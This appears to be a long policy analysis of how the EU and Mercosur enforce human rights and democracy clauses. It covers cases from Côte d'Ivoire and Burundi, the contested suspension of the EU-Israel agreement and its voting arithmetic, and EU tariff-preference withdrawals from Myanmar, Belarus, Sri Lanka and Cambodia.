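In August 2004 the Commission proposed consultations with Côte d'Ivoire over serious human rights violations, and the Council refused. Civil war was threatening, thousands of EU citizens lived in the country, the EU was involved in a UN peace process there, and the Ivorian government was uncooperative. Ministers thought they would have more influence by keeping relations as normal as possible. At about the same time, the EU went ahead with consultations with Togo, whose government had asked for them.

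Both decisions make sense as diplomacy, but together they would give a government that understood them a reason not to cooperate. Togo's government came under scrutiny after volunteering for it, while Côte d'Ivoire's resisted scrutiny and avoided it.

Côte d'Ivoire was the only country for which the Council turned down a Commission proposal between 1996 and 2014. The Commission asks EU governments for their views first and seldom makes a proposal it expects them to reject, so most disagreements end before a proposal is made and do not appear in this count.

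### Burundi, 2015 to 2022

Burundi was the last case under Cotonou in the Parliament's count. President Pierre Nkurunziza's bid for a third term in 2015 set off violent unrest. The EU held consultations with his government on 8 December. The government promised to clarify some points and speed up certain court cases, but the EU found that the government's answers did not adequately address the breach. Karzi treats Burundi as a case that began with a coup, whereas the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2021) describes a deteriorating situation before the elections.

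On 14 March 2016 the Council suspended all financial support that directly benefited Burundi's administration, including payments into its budget. The suspension lasted almost six years.

Burundi elected a new president, Évariste Ndayishimiye, in May 2020. His government agreed a roadmap of reforms with the EU, and large numbers of refugees returned. In May 2021 the EU's ambassadors in Burundi recommended lifting the measures. The Commission agreed that the reasons for them no longer applied, so Cotonou required the EU to revoke them.

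The same proposal lists many unresolved problems. The Commission still wanted Burundi to release political prisoners, reduce arbitrary arrests and control the Imbonerakure, a group it linked to political violence. The Commission expected that lifting the measures would build trust and strengthen the EU's position in Burundi relative to "other global actors".

In February 2022, all 27 member states approved the decision to resume EU funding to Burundi. Lewis Mudge of Human Rights Watch objected that the government was still detaining and torturing perceived opponents, and that state agents and members of the ruling party's youth league were killing people with near total impunity. The EU's new funding plan ran to 2024 and included 55 million euros for economic growth, 104 million for basic services, 25 million for governance and 7 million for civil society (Chadwick 2022, *Rights activists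 sound alarm as EU resumes funding to Burundi*).

Burundi clearly reached the fifth stage of enforcement, because its government lost EU money for years. It is harder to say whether its conduct changed enough. The EU lifted the suspension largely because of a peaceful change of president and promises of reform, while abuses similar to those that had prompted it continued. The Council also kept its travel bans and asset freezes on individual Burundians.

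### Aid and trade

In case after case, the EU cut, delayed or redirected aid but did not restrict trade. After Fiji's coup of May 2000, for example, the EU withheld new aid programmes until the country had free elections and a legitimate government. It let existing projects continue and preserved Fijian sugar exporters' special access to the European market.

Aid from all donors was about 2% of Fiji's economic output, and only 16% of that aid came from Europe when the consultations began. Exports were worth 44.5% of output. Laakso and colleagues report a common view in Fiji that the country needed access to foreign markets more than it needed foreign aid. The EU had therefore withheld the less valuable benefit. That spared sugar workers but also limited the pressure on those who had staged the coup.

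Member states can also weaken an EU aid cut by acting on their own. Measures under Article 96 apply to the EU's own funds, and governments disagree about how far they should affect national aid programmes. When the EU reduced its support for Guinea, France increased its bilateral aid, so Guinea's government lost less than the EU's decision suggested. Guinea is also an unusual case because the EU invoked the clause partly to find a legal basis for one member state's refusal to sign the country's new aid package.

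In 2019, Zamfir found that the EU had never used the clause to suspend trade preferences. That appears to have still been true in early 2024, because the Parliament's later count includes only one activation after 2014, which must be Burundi, where the EU suspended aid rather than trade preferences. The dispute over Israel's association agreement has since raised the question of suspending trade preferences again.

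The EU suspended part of its agreement with Syria in 2011, but this does not contradict Zamfir's finding, because that agreement had no human rights clause to activate. Syria is the only one of the three cases Karzi examines in detail in which the EU suspended part of an agreement.

### The coups since 2020

Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023. The European Democracy Hub's *Crafting an EU strategy for coups* counts nine coups in Africa within three years and calls the EU's response fragmented. All three countries belonged to the ACP group, and Article 96 was written for such cases.

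Yet the Parliament's figure implies that the EU held no formal consultations over any of these coups. The EU could still have withheld aid without them. But if the figure is right, the EU no longer holds consultations after every clear-cut coup, which had been the most dependable pattern in the earlier record.

The earlier pattern depended on coup leaders wanting the EU's money and recognition. A junta with other foreign backers needs both less, and the Commission's remark about "other global actors" in Burundi suggests it was aware of this competition. The Samoa Agreement sets firmer deadlines, but they do not make a military government more interested in talks.

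## Checking who must agree: the EU and Israel, and Mercosur

After a finding that a partner has broken a values clause, governments still have to vote for a response. In September 2025 the European Commission concluded that Israel had seriously breached its agreement with the EU, but more than a year later the Council had not withdrawn any of Israel's trade benefits. The members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, acted much faster in 2012, when they suspended Paraguay one week after its congress removed the president.

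### From review to proposal

The EU-Israel Association Agreement came into force in 2000 and gives Israeli exporters preferential access to the EU market. Article 2 is its essential elements clause, and Article 79 is its non-execution clause. The EU is Israel's largest trading partner, and their trade in goods came to 42.6 billion euros in 2024, according to Reuters' *EU divided on suspension of Israel pact as Spain pushes for action* (2026).

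In 2017 the European Commission's lawyers advised that the EU could lawfully suspend all or part of its trade deal with Israel over breaches of international law in the West Bank. The Express Tribune's *Leaked EU legal opinion says bloc can suspend trade deal with Israel* (2026) describes their memo, which stayed confidential until it leaked in June 2026. In November 2024 Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, proposed suspending only the political dialogue with Israel, which would have cost Israeli exporters nothing. Agence Europe's *European ministers fail to agree on measures against Israel* reports that foreign ministers did not support even that.

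In 2025 Borrell's successor, Kaja Kallas, reviewed Israel's compliance with Article 2, with the support of a majority of member states. According to EEAS's *Petition response* (2026), a letter from the EU's diplomatic service, the review found "indications that Israel would be in breach of its obligations". Press accounts sometimes omit this hedge. For example, The National's *EU pressure rising to ban trade with Israeli settlements in West Bank* (2026) reports that the review concluded Israel had breached the clause. Ministers discussed a list of possible responses in July 2025 but adopted none.

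The European Commission was more direct. Soon after Israel announced a humanitarian truce on 27 July 2025, the Commission proposed suspending part of Israel's participation in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It acknowledged that more aid was reaching Gaza but judged the improvement too small. In September it called the violation of Article 2 a "serious material breach" and argued that the situation was urgent enough for the EU to act without first going to the Association Council, the joint body that oversees the agreement. The grounds included Israel's military intervention, its blockade of humanitarian aid and widespread famine.

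On 17 September the Commission asked the Council to suspend the agreement's main trade concessions. About 5.8 billion euros of Israeli exports would then have faced the tariffs that the EU charges countries without a trade deal. The Commission estimated the extra duties at about 227 million euros a year, or roughly 4% of the value of those goods. The Brussels Times' *European Commission proposes sanctions against Israel, hopes to end Gaza war* reports that the suspension would take effect 30 days after the EU notified the Association Council, and that the Commission might withdraw the proposal if the war ended and conditions in Gaza improved.

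Without needing the Council's approval, the Commission froze its bilateral support to Israel, except for funding for civil society and Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial. The freeze covered yearly allocations from 2025 to 2027 (*Commission proposes suspension of trade concessions with Israel*, 2025). Israel therefore lost some EU funding but kept its tariff cuts, the same combination that the EU usually chose for African, Caribbean and Pacific states.

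### The arithmetic of a qualified majority

Because trade policy belongs to the EU rather than to its member states, the trade suspension needs only a qualified majority in the Council: at least 15 states with at least 65% of the population. Both thresholds are based on all member states, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35% of the population, so the three largest countries cannot block a measure by themselves.

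Eurostat estimates that the EU had 450.4 million people in January 2025, and 65% of that is about 293 million. Germany had 18.6% of the population, France 15.2%, Italy 13.1%, Spain 10.9% and Poland 8.1%. The table shows what happens if the listed states withhold their votes and every other state supports the measure.

| States withholding support | Their share of the population | In favour | Result |
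|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Italy | 31.6% | 25 states, 68.4% | Adopted |
| Germany, Italy and Czechia | 34.1% | 24 states, 65.9% | Adopted |
| Germany, Italy, Czechia and Hungary | 36.2% | 23 states, 63.8% | Blocked |
| Germany, Czechia, Hungary, Austria and Slovakia | 26.3% | 22 states, 73.7% | Adopted |

Jewish News' *EU seeks to advance trade ban on Israeli settlements* (2026) names Germany, Italy, Hungary and Czechia as consistent opponents of suspension. Those four can block it even if the other 23 member states vote in favor. Without Italy, the other three have 23.1% of the EU's population and would need more allies, such as both Poland and Romania, to block it.

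Spain, Ireland, Slovenia and Belgium pushed hardest for action, but they carry little weight by comparison. Together they have about 15% of the EU's population, roughly as much as France alone.

### The April 2026 meeting

Before foreign ministers met in Luxembourg on 21 April 2026, Spain, Ireland and Slovenia wrote to Kallas asking the EU to act on the agreement. Murray (2026), in *EU ministers reject calls to suspend Israeli trade agreement over 'war crimes'*, reports that Kallas found too little support for a full or partial suspension and saw no change in governments' positions.

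Governments can avoid going on record in these discussions. When the Council failed to advance the suspension, ministers had no vote on their agenda because there was no qualified majority, according to *Council once again fails to suspend EU–Israel Association Agreement despite clear breaches*, a statement by the centre-left S&D Group in the European Parliament. The Spanish foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, wanted a vote anyway, saying in May: "Let's see how many of us are in agreement and who is not" (NPR, *EU diplomats agree to sanction Hamas leaders and Israeli settlers*, 2026). A vote would have failed, but it would have shown which governments were responsible. Without one, a hesitant government can let Germany and Italy take the blame, and outsiders have to rely on Kallas's judgement of where governments stand.

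The three governments that wrote the letter described conditions in Gaza as unbearable, citing ceasefire violations and a shortage of aid. They also accused West Bank settlers of acting with impunity. Their other complaints included attacks on civilians in Lebanon and a new Israeli death penalty law. Albares said Europe's credibility was at stake. The Government of Ireland's *Taoiseach Micheál Martin welcomes proposal by European Commission* records that when the Commission made its proposal in 2025, Martin, the Irish prime minister, cited a UN inquiry's finding that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Belgium wanted at least a partial suspension but accepted that a full one was probably out of reach.

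Germany criticised the death penalty law and settler violence too, but its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, wanted to pursue a two-state solution through "critical, constructive dialogue with Israel". Germany also questioned the legal basis for suspending the agreement. Italy's Antonio Tajani argued that trade measures would hurt ordinary Israelis, "who often have nothing to do with the acts committed by the military" (L'Orient Today, *Spain and Israel push to suspend EU trade pact with Israel*, 2026). Denmark's minister saw no majority for any action on the agreement and pointed to the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon.

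Israel called the Commission's proposals "morally and politically distorted". Its government says it is fighting a defensive war that Hamas began with the attack of 7 October 2023. It attributes settler violence to a "fringe minority" and rejects the view, held by the UN and many governments, that the settlements are illegal.

Tajani's objection echoes the EU's 1995 caution against penalising a population, but applied strictly it would rule out almost any tariff increase. The German argument depends on what dialogue achieves. Ministers chose to keep the dialogue going in 2024, and by 2026 Germany was itself complaining about new Israeli measures. That is a poor result, but suspension would not necessarily have done better, since extra duties worth 4% of some exports are a small cost to a government that believes it is fighting for the country's survival.

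### Would a full suspension need unanimity?

Most officials and journalists assume that suspending the whole agreement would require all 27 states to agree. Kallas said that a full suspension required a "unified position", though Euronews (2026) pointed out that the EU treaties do not state this explicitly.

The usual view that suspending an association agreement requires unanimity rests on Article 218(8) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article requires the Council to decide by qualified majority "throughout the procedure" for international agreements, but unanimously for association agreements. The legal scholar Merijn Chamon disputes this reading in Verfassungsblog's *Suspension of EU Association Agreements Does Not Require Unanimity* (2025). Chamon argues that "the procedure" means the steps in the preceding paragraphs, such as opening negotiations, signing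 and concluding an agreement. Suspension comes afterwards, in Article 218(9), and EU courts read exceptions to a general rule narrowly.

Chamon also relies on a ruling about the association agreement with Turkey. The Court of Justice held that a qualified majority was enough for a decision that only implemented an association agreement, without concluding one or changing its institutional framework. By analogy, a suspension should need only a qualified majority, since it temporarily stops a treaty from operating without changing its text.

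A later case about an agreement with Kazakhstan complicates the argument. The judges held that one of the unanimity rules in Article 218(8), for fields where EU decisions need unanimity, also applies to some decisions under Article 218(9). The agreement with Israel provides for political dialogue as well as trade, so a government could argue that suspending all of it is partly a foreign policy decision. A reader of the article also objected that a suspension lasts until somebody lifts it, so in practice it may change the institutional framework as much as an amendment would. Neither court case concerned a suspension, so both sides are arguing by analogy.

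Chamon's reading would not have changed the outcome in April 2026. The Council lacked a qualified majority even for the narrower trade measure, so it would have lacked one for full suspension too. The rule would matter if Italy or Germany changed sides. The Council might then be able to suspend the whole agreement under Chamon's reading, whereas under the usual view Czechia or Hungary alone could block it.

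### Settlement goods and the choice of rule

After April the argument shifted to goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. These goods receive no preferences under the Association Agreement, so restricting them would not enforce Article 2. France and Sweden had proposed tariffs on them, and others wanted a complete ban.

The National counted 12 member states that seemed open to some restriction, and named Austria, Denmark and Slovakia among the possible swing states. If Spain is included, the 12 have 61.8% of the EU's population. Adding those three would bring the total to 15 states and 66.4%, just enough to pass the measure. If any one of the 15 dropped out, it would fail.

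That calculation assumes the restriction counts as trade policy. If it counts as foreign policy, it needs unanimity. In July 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that a ban was a trade measure, and Belgium agreed, according to Eunews (2026). Forty legal scholars had made a similar case in an open letter the month before. Germany insisted on unanimity and noted that the Commission had also said it was required. Kallas disagreed with Germany, and Globes' *Germany opposes EU trade embargo on settlements* (2026) describes the question as a conflict between Kallas and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

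*Time for an import ban*, an opinion article in IPS Journal, warns that if Germany insists on unanimity, people will suspect that its legal view depends on the result it wants. Governments that want a ban could face the same suspicion, since they tend to conclude that a qualified majority is enough.

On 13 July ministers overwhelmingly backed some kind of clampdown on settlement trade, according to Euronews' *Full ban on settlement trade gets ‘most' EU support, Kallas says* (2026). Ten days later their ambassadors failed to agree on the next steps. Euronews' *EU struggling to find path to sanctioning Israeli settlements* (2026) reports that no option had a majority, which suggests that the governments in favour of acting were divided among tariffs, a ban and other controls. Euronews' *11 European nations to sanction Israeli settlements in the West Bank* (2026) reports that in September, 11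 European countries and Canada went ahead without the EU and announced their own trade sanctions on the settlements.

### The citizens' initiative

On 12 November 2026 campaigners submitted a European citizens' initiative calling for full suspension of the agreement over Israel's human rights violations. Members of the public can use this procedure to ask the Commission to propose EU action if they collect a million valid signatures and meet the signature thresholds in at least seven member states. This initiative had 1,117,104 signatures and met the threshold in 12 states, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU to review petition to suspend Israel agreement*.

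The Commission will meet the organisers, and the European Parliament will hold a public hearing. The Commission must reply by 12 May 2027, explaining what it will do and why, but it does not have to endorse the request.

Even after a favourable reply, the main obstacle would still be getting the Council's approval. The Commission proposed a partial suspension in September 2025, and the EEAS letter of August 2026 indicates that the Council was still discussing the measures that needed its approval. A second proposal would go to the same governments. The signatures could still matter if they made it politically harder at home for a government, especially Italy's, to oppose suspension.

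### Mercosur's democracy clause

Mercosur's members can suspend one of their own. In 1996, Brazil and Argentina helped stop an attempted coup in Paraguay. In 1998, Mercosur's four founding members (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay) signed the Ushuaia Protocol with Bolivia and Chile. The protocol makes fully functioning democratic institutions an essential condition of regional integration.

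If a member's democratic order breaks down, the others must first consult one another and the member concerned. If the talks fail, they may suspend its right to take part in Mercosur's bodies, or even its rights and obligations under the bloc's treaties. They decide by consensus, and the accused member has no vote. When the bloc had four members, suspending one therefore required the other three to agree.

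**Paraguay, 2012.** Paraguay's lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo on 21 June 2012, days after a clash between police and landless farmers killed 17 people. The Senate removed Lugo the next day by 39 votes to 4, after giving the defence about two hours. The new government said congress had followed the constitution. The presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay considered the trial too hasty to be fair, and on 29 June they suspended Paraguay from Mercosur's meetings.

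The other three members imposed no economic sanctions, and Paraguay went on trading with its neighbours on the same terms, but it lost its vote. At the same summit, the three agreed to admit Venezuela as a full member, a step Paraguay's Senate had blocked for years. Uruguay's president, José Mujica, later defended that decision by saying that political considerations outweighed the legal ones.

Paraguay objected that its partners had denied it a proper hearing. It asked Mercosur's review tribunal to rule under its urgent procedure, but the tribunal declined to hear the case that way and did not decide whether the suspension was lawful. The Organization of American States looked at the same impeachment and did not suspend Paraguay.

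Mercosur readmitted Paraguay in August 2013, when the newly elected president, Horacio Cartes, took office. The election had been due in April 2013 anyway, so it is weak evidence that the suspension changed anything. Lugo never returned to the presidency.

Mercosur's four founding members made two separate decisions against Venezuela, which accounts of its suspension often merge. In December 2016 they stopped it from exercising its membership rights because it had missed a deadline for adopting Mercosur's rules, including a trade agreement and a human rights protocol. They did not invoke the democracy clause, the Ushuaia Protocol, until 5 August 2017, after the government of Nicolás Maduro had organised an election for a constituent assembly that could override the opposition-controlled legislature.

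All four foreign ministers agreed to the 2017 suspension. They again did not restrict trade, saying they did not want to make life harder for Venezuelans. Venezuela had already lost its vote in 2016, so the suspension took little more from it. Its economy was collapsing for other reasons, and the constituent assembly sat until the end of 2020. At the end of 2025 Venezuela was still suspended.

### Voting rules and political interest

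Two EU measures against Israel, sanctions on violent settlers and a trade suspension, allow an unusually direct comparison of who must agree. The sanctions need unanimity, and Hungary had repeatedly vetoed them. Israel Hayom's *Israel faces sanctions trade restrictions as EU convenes* (2026) points out that the trade suspension depended on the large states, so Hungary's veto had never mattered for it. After Hungary changed government in May 2026, ministers agreed on a new package of sanctions against settlers and Hamas leaders, and the Council adopted it on 28 May. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called the sanctions arbitrary and political.

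| Measure | Who had to agree | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on Commission support to Israel | The Commission alone | Imposed in September 2025 |
| Sanctions on violent settlers | All 27 states | New package adopted in May 2026 |
| Suspension of trade concessions | Qualified majority | Proposed in September 2025, not adopted |
| Restrictions on settlement goods | Disputed | No EU decision; some states acting alone |

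The Council thus adopted the measure with the stricter voting rule but not the one with the easier rule. Sanctions on individual settlers had few consequences for EU governments, and even Germany, which opposed trade measures, could accept them. Ending trade concessions would affect a whole economy and an important relationship. The easier rule did not make up for that difference, just as it had not in 2004, when the Council refused to open talks with Côte d'Ivoire.

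Mercosur's consensus rule stayed the same while its members' governments changed, so its responses to Venezuela can be compared over time. In 2014 more than 40 people died during protests in Venezuela and the authorities jailed the opposition leader Leopoldo López, but Mercosur did not invoke its democracy clause. Argentina and Brazil then had left-wing presidents who were friendly to Maduro. By the end of 2016 both had conservative presidents who were not, and Venezuela had lost its rights in the bloc. Venezuela's government had also become more repressive by then, so politics does not explain all of the change. But the same rule would have allowed Mercosur to act in 2014 if its governments had wanted to.

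Mercosur's members did not restrict trade in either case, so no exporter in Brazil or Argentina had a reason to lobby against the decision, which probably made it easier to agree. In 2012 the suspending governments also got something they wanted, the admission of Venezuela. Mercosur acted faster than the EU, but the EU was trying to agree on a penalty that Mercosur never attempted, so the difference in speed does not show that a regional bloc enforces its clause more strictly than the EU does.

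The voting rule determines which governments' interests matter. Hungary, with about 2% of the EU's population, could stop sanctions alone because they required unanimity, but it needed Germany and Italy on its side to block the trade suspension, which required only a qualified majority. Italy's government is therefore the one to watch on the suspension. If Italy voted for it, Germany would have to find several more states to block it. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Giorgia Meloni's government had begun to move away from its strong support for Israel, under domestic pressure and after a dispute with an Israeli minister.

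## Withdrawing tariff preferences: the EU and US schemes for developing countries

The EU has withdrawn tariff preferences over human rights or labour rights from Myanmar (1997), Belarus (2007), Sri Lanka (2010) and Cambodia (2020). Each time it acted under the law that governs its unilateral preferences (GSP, GSP+ and EBA). It has never withdrawn preferences under the human rights clauses in its negotiated agreements. The United States has withdrawn preferences more often under a similar law for African countries, and has restored them to several of those countries.

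### Why preferences are easier to withdraw

A government that withdraws a unilateral preference does not break a treaty. World trade rules allow rich economies to charge developing countries lower tariffs but do not require them to. They can therefore write conditions into their own laws, as long as they treat similar countries alike, and decide for themselves whether a country has met them. After the EU withdraws a preference, the country's exports face its standard tariffs. In a 2007 briefing, *EU-Belarus Relations*, the Commission called this "the cancellation of a privilege" and denied that it was a political sanction.

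The country facing withdrawal usually needs the trade more than the EU or US does. For example, the EU bought 45% of Cambodia's exports in 2018, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020).

A change in the voting rule has also made withdrawal easier. The Council adopted the first three withdrawals, so enough governments had to vote for them. The Commission decided Cambodia's case through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Council or the Parliament objects. *Why Cambodia?*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, therefore describes the Commission as the main decision maker.

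The Council can object to a withdrawal like Cambodia's only by qualified majority. The four states that can block the Israeli trade suspension by withholding their votes would have to persuade at least 11 others to vote against such a withdrawal.

### The procedure and the 2026 reform

The current EU rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force in July 2026. The new preferences start on 1 January 2027 and cover 65 countries (European Commission, *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027*, 2026).

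The Commission monitors countries most closely under GSP+. It reviews each beneficiary in three-year cycles and must visit at least once per cycle. Each country must also publish a plan of action. For the other schemes, the Commission relies more on existing diplomatic talks. Anyone with evidence of a violation can submit a complaint.

If monitoring and talks fail, the Commission can open a withdrawal procedure by one of three routes.

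| Step | Ordinary route, all schemes | Urgent route, all schemes | Broken GSP+ undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for opening a case | Sufficient grounds, such as serious and systematic violations | Exceptionally grave violations that need a rapid response | Reasonable doubt that the country is keeping its promises |
| Examination | 6 months of monitoring | 2 months of monitoring | Up to 3 months for the country to reply |
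| Decision | Within 6 more months | Within 5 more months | Within 3 more months |
| Higher tariffs begin | 6 months after the decision | 1 month after publication | 6 months after the decision |
| Longest total | 18 months | About 8 months | 12 months |

Under the ordinary procedure, the Commission sends the country a report on its findings, and the country has up to a month to comment. The delay before tariffs rise gives exporters time to adjust and the government a last chance to comply. If the government complies, the Commission can repeal the withdrawal before it takes effect.

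The GSP+ route is stricter on paper than the ordinary one. The country has to prove that it has kept its undertakings, and if it has not, the EU "shall" withdraw the preferences, where the ordinary route says "may". But the Commission has to open a case only when it has a reasonable doubt about the country's compliance, and nobody else's doubt triggers that duty. The law also describes withdrawal as a last resort.

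The reform introduces the urgent route. It also adds five conventions to the list, including those on disability rights and organised crime, and replaces the Kyoto Protocol with the Paris Agreement. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council signs off reinforced rules on trade preferences for developing countries*, the Council presents the urgent route as a way of tying market access more closely to respect for these conventions.

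Another change, which has little to do with values, lets the EU withdraw preferences from a country that persistently fails to take back its own nationals who are in the EU illegally. The EU must first hold at least a year of talks, and the condition does not apply to the least developed countries until 2029. Because the EU can now attach a second demand to the same tariff cuts, a government with a poor human rights record may hope that cooperating on deportations will make the EU more patient about that record.

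### Four withdrawals

| Country | Reason | Trade or benefit affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Forced labour | All exports eligible for GSP | April 1997 to June 2012 |
| Belarus | Violations of trade union rights | 388 million euros of exports in 2005 | June 2007 to the present |
| Sri Lanka | Failure to implement three UN human rights conventions | GSP+ benefits worth over 100 million dollars in 2008 | August 2010 to May 2017 |
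| Cambodia | Repression of the opposition, media and civil society | About 1 billion euros of exports a year | August 2020 to the present |

**Myanmar.** Two trade union confederations complained to the European Commission in June 1995 that Myanmar was using forced labour. Its government replied that colonial-era laws on towns and villages allowed it to make people work, and that international labour rules exempted such work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets those rules, rejected this reading. Myanmar then refused to admit a fact-finding team. The investigation found that the authorities routinely used forced labour for military operations and building projects, often with violent reprisals. The Council of the European Union withdrew all of the country's preferences in *Council Regulation (EC) No 552/97* (1997).

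The penalty probably became more expensive in 2001, when duty-free access under EBA began and Myanmar remained excluded. The EU restored its preferences only after the military had handed power to a nominally civilian government, which began to work with the ILO. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/607* (2013), the EU did so because the ILO had decided in June 2012 that keeping its own restrictions would no longer help, and because the Commission had concluded that violations were no longer "serious and systematic". That standard is lower than the one in the 1997 regulation, which demanded an end to forced labour.

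**Belarus.** This case also began with a union complaint, in January 2003, but took more than four years. An ILO inquiry made 12 recommendations in 2004, and Belarus missed the deadline for carrying them out. The Commission then gave it six months to commit to them. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Council Regulation (EC) No 1933/2006* (2007) describes three letters from Belarus in 2006, none of which contained a firm commitment. That December, the Council decided to withdraw the tariff preferences, and the withdrawal took effect on 21 June 2007.

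The ICFTU (2006), one of the union confederations behind the complaint, put the exports that benefited from GSP at 388 million euros in 2005. Total EU imports from Belarus were 4.35 billion euros the following year, so the withdrawal affected roughly 9% of the trade. More than 60% of total imports were oil products made largely from Russian crude. In its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Belarus* (2006), the government called the decision short-sighted and contrary to the EU's stated aim of supporting the Belarusian people.

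The withdrawal is still in force more than 19 years later, and the 2026 regulation keeps it because the reasons for it "are still valid". Belarus lost a small part of its trade with the EU while Russia remained a much larger customer, so the government had little economic reason to allow independent unions.

**Sri Lanka.** In October 2008 the European Commission began investigating whether Sri Lanka was implementing its laws on civil and political rights, torture and the rights of the child. Sri Lanka refused to take part. The Council of the European Union's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 143/2010* (2010) withdrew the country's GSP+ preferences after the Commission found that Sri Lanka was not implementing these laws effectively. In June 2010 the EU offered to postpone the withdrawal, but the government did not reply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will not make proposals for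 deferring temporary withdrawal of GSP* (2010).

Global Issues' *Halt in EU Tariff Scheme Gives Workers the Jitters* (2010) reported that EU officials valued the concession at over 100 million dollars in 2008. Sri Lanka kept the less generous standard GSP, which took 20% off normal duties on clothing. The duty on a shirt normally taxed at 12% therefore rose from zero to 9.6%.

Sri Lanka's total exports to the EU still grew by 13%, from 2.12 billion euros in 2010 to 2.40 billion in 2016, according to the Sri Lankan Department of Commerce's *EU- Generalized System of Preference & Sri Lanka* (2021). Exports that used a preference fell by 13% over the same period, to 1.11 billion. The department suggests that reliable delivery and long relationships with buyers mattered more to some importers than the duty, and that some exporters may have cut their prices. Any that did so to keep their orders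 lost money, so the rise in exports does not mean that the withdrawal was harmless. The Ceylon Chamber of Commerce's *Continuation of GSP+ vital to maintain export momentum* (2021) lists clothing, ceramics and jewellery among the products that lost ground.

The EU readmitted Sri Lanka to GSP+ on 19 May 2017, after a new president and government took office in 2015. Its envoy said the restoration was worth more than 300 million euros a year, according to Business Standard's *Lanka gets back EU tariff concessions*. That estimate looks high. Many clothing exporters do not claim the preference because they cannot easily meet its rules on where cloth comes from. In 2019, Sri Lankan goods worth about 1.6 billion euros used preferences. A 9.6% saving on all of them would have been about 153 million euros, roughly half the envoy's figure.

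Cambodia was the first country to face a withdrawal procedure under EBA. In November 2017 its Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and the authorities removed 5,007 of the party's local councillors. The ruling party won all 125 seats in the National Assembly in July 2018. The government argued that the opposition party's leader, Kem Sokha, had plotted with a foreign power and that the court's decision was an internal matter.

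The Commission opened the procedure on 11 February 2019. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 12 February 2020 found serious and systematic violations of the rights to political participation, free expression, assembly and association. The higher tariffs took effect on 12 August 2020.

The threat produced some results before then. Cambodia settled many court cases against union leaders and made progress on land disputes in the sugar industry. The Commission cited this progress, the country's need for a wider range of exports and the effect on workers as reasons to withdraw only some of the preferences, though these included the tariff cut for sugar.

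Cambodia made no comparable concessions on political competition. In 2023 a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years for treason, and the election authorities barred the strongest remaining opposition party from that year's vote. The government could drop charges against a union organiser without endangering its hold on power, but a free election might have removed it from office. The 2026 regulation has kept Cambodia's higher tariffs in place as well, six years after the withdrawal.

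Both countries that regained their preferences did so after a change of government. The leaders who had lost the preferences did not change their conduct to get them back. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a tariff penalty can last as long as the government it targets.

### What the withdrawal cost Cambodia

Cambodia exported goods worth 5.4 billion euros to the EU in 2018, of which 5.2 billion entered under EBA preferences. The EU withdrew preferences for some clothing and footwear and for all travel goods and sugar, which made up about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, or 1 billion euros a year (WorldECR's *Commission ‘partially withdraws’ Cambodia’s preferential access to the EU market*). DFDL's *Cambodia Alert*, a note from a law firm, gives duties of 1.7% to 12% on these products.

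If the volume and price of this trade had stayed the same, the yearly duty would have been 1 billion euros times the average rate. That rate depends on the mix of products, so the middle row below is only an illustration.

| Average duty | Yearly duty | Share of Cambodia's exports to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 17 million euros | 0.3% |
| 8% | 80 million euros | 1.5% |
| 12% | 120 million euros | 2.2% |

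The European importer pays the duty at the border but may demand a lower price from the factory. With a 12% duty, a Cambodian exporter would have to cut the price of a 100-euro shirt to 89.29 euros to keep the importer's cost the same. If every exporter did this, Cambodia would lose about 107 million euros a year.

Lost orders could cost more than the duty. If European buyers moved a quarter of the affected orders to other countries, Cambodia would lose 250 million euros in sales, although its factories would save on materials and wages. The pandemic was disrupting clothing orders when the tariffs rose in August 2020, so a fall in exports that year is poor evidence of the withdrawal's effect.

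The highest estimate of the duties on Cambodian exports is about half of what the Commission proposed to charge on Israeli exports. But Cambodia's economy is much smaller, and the EU actually imposed the duties on its exports.

### Serious violations without a withdrawal

Sri Lanka's return to GSP+ shows that a government can qualify despite a poor human rights record. In December 2016 the UN's torture committee reported "continued and consistent allegations" of widespread torture in police custody, and a month later the Commission proposed to readmit the country.

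The European Commission's *Report on assessment of the application for GSP+ by Sri Lanka* (2017) argues that all developing countries have trouble implementing the conventions and even developed countries fall short in places, so only a "serious failure" should keep a country out. To decide whether a failure is serious, the Commission weighs the shortcomings that monitoring bodies have found against signs of progress and the constraints on the government. It credits Sri Lanka with a new human rights commission, a law creating an office to trace missing people and the government's stated willingness to reform.

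There is a case for this approach, because Sri Lanka was cooperating with UN bodies for the first time in years and a refusal could have discouraged the reformers. But many of the improvements were laws, plans and instructions whose effects nobody could yet measure. The EU's own envoy acknowledged that torture and forced child marriage were still being reported. Some members of the European Parliament tried to block the readmission but lost by 436 votes to 119 (European Parliament, 2017).

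In June 2021 the European Parliament passed a resolution about arrests under Sri Lanka's Prevention of Terrorism Act, which the Sri Lankan government had promised to replace when it regained GSP+. The Commission did not withdraw the preferences. In 2023 it sent the Council another assessment, *EU Special Incentive Arrangement for Sustainable Development and Good Governance (GSP+)*, covering 2020 to 2022, and its trade page lists Sri Lanka as the scheme's third-largest beneficiary. In April 2021 the Parliament asked for an immediate review of Pakistan's GSP+ status over its blasphemy laws, but Pakistan has also kept the preferences.

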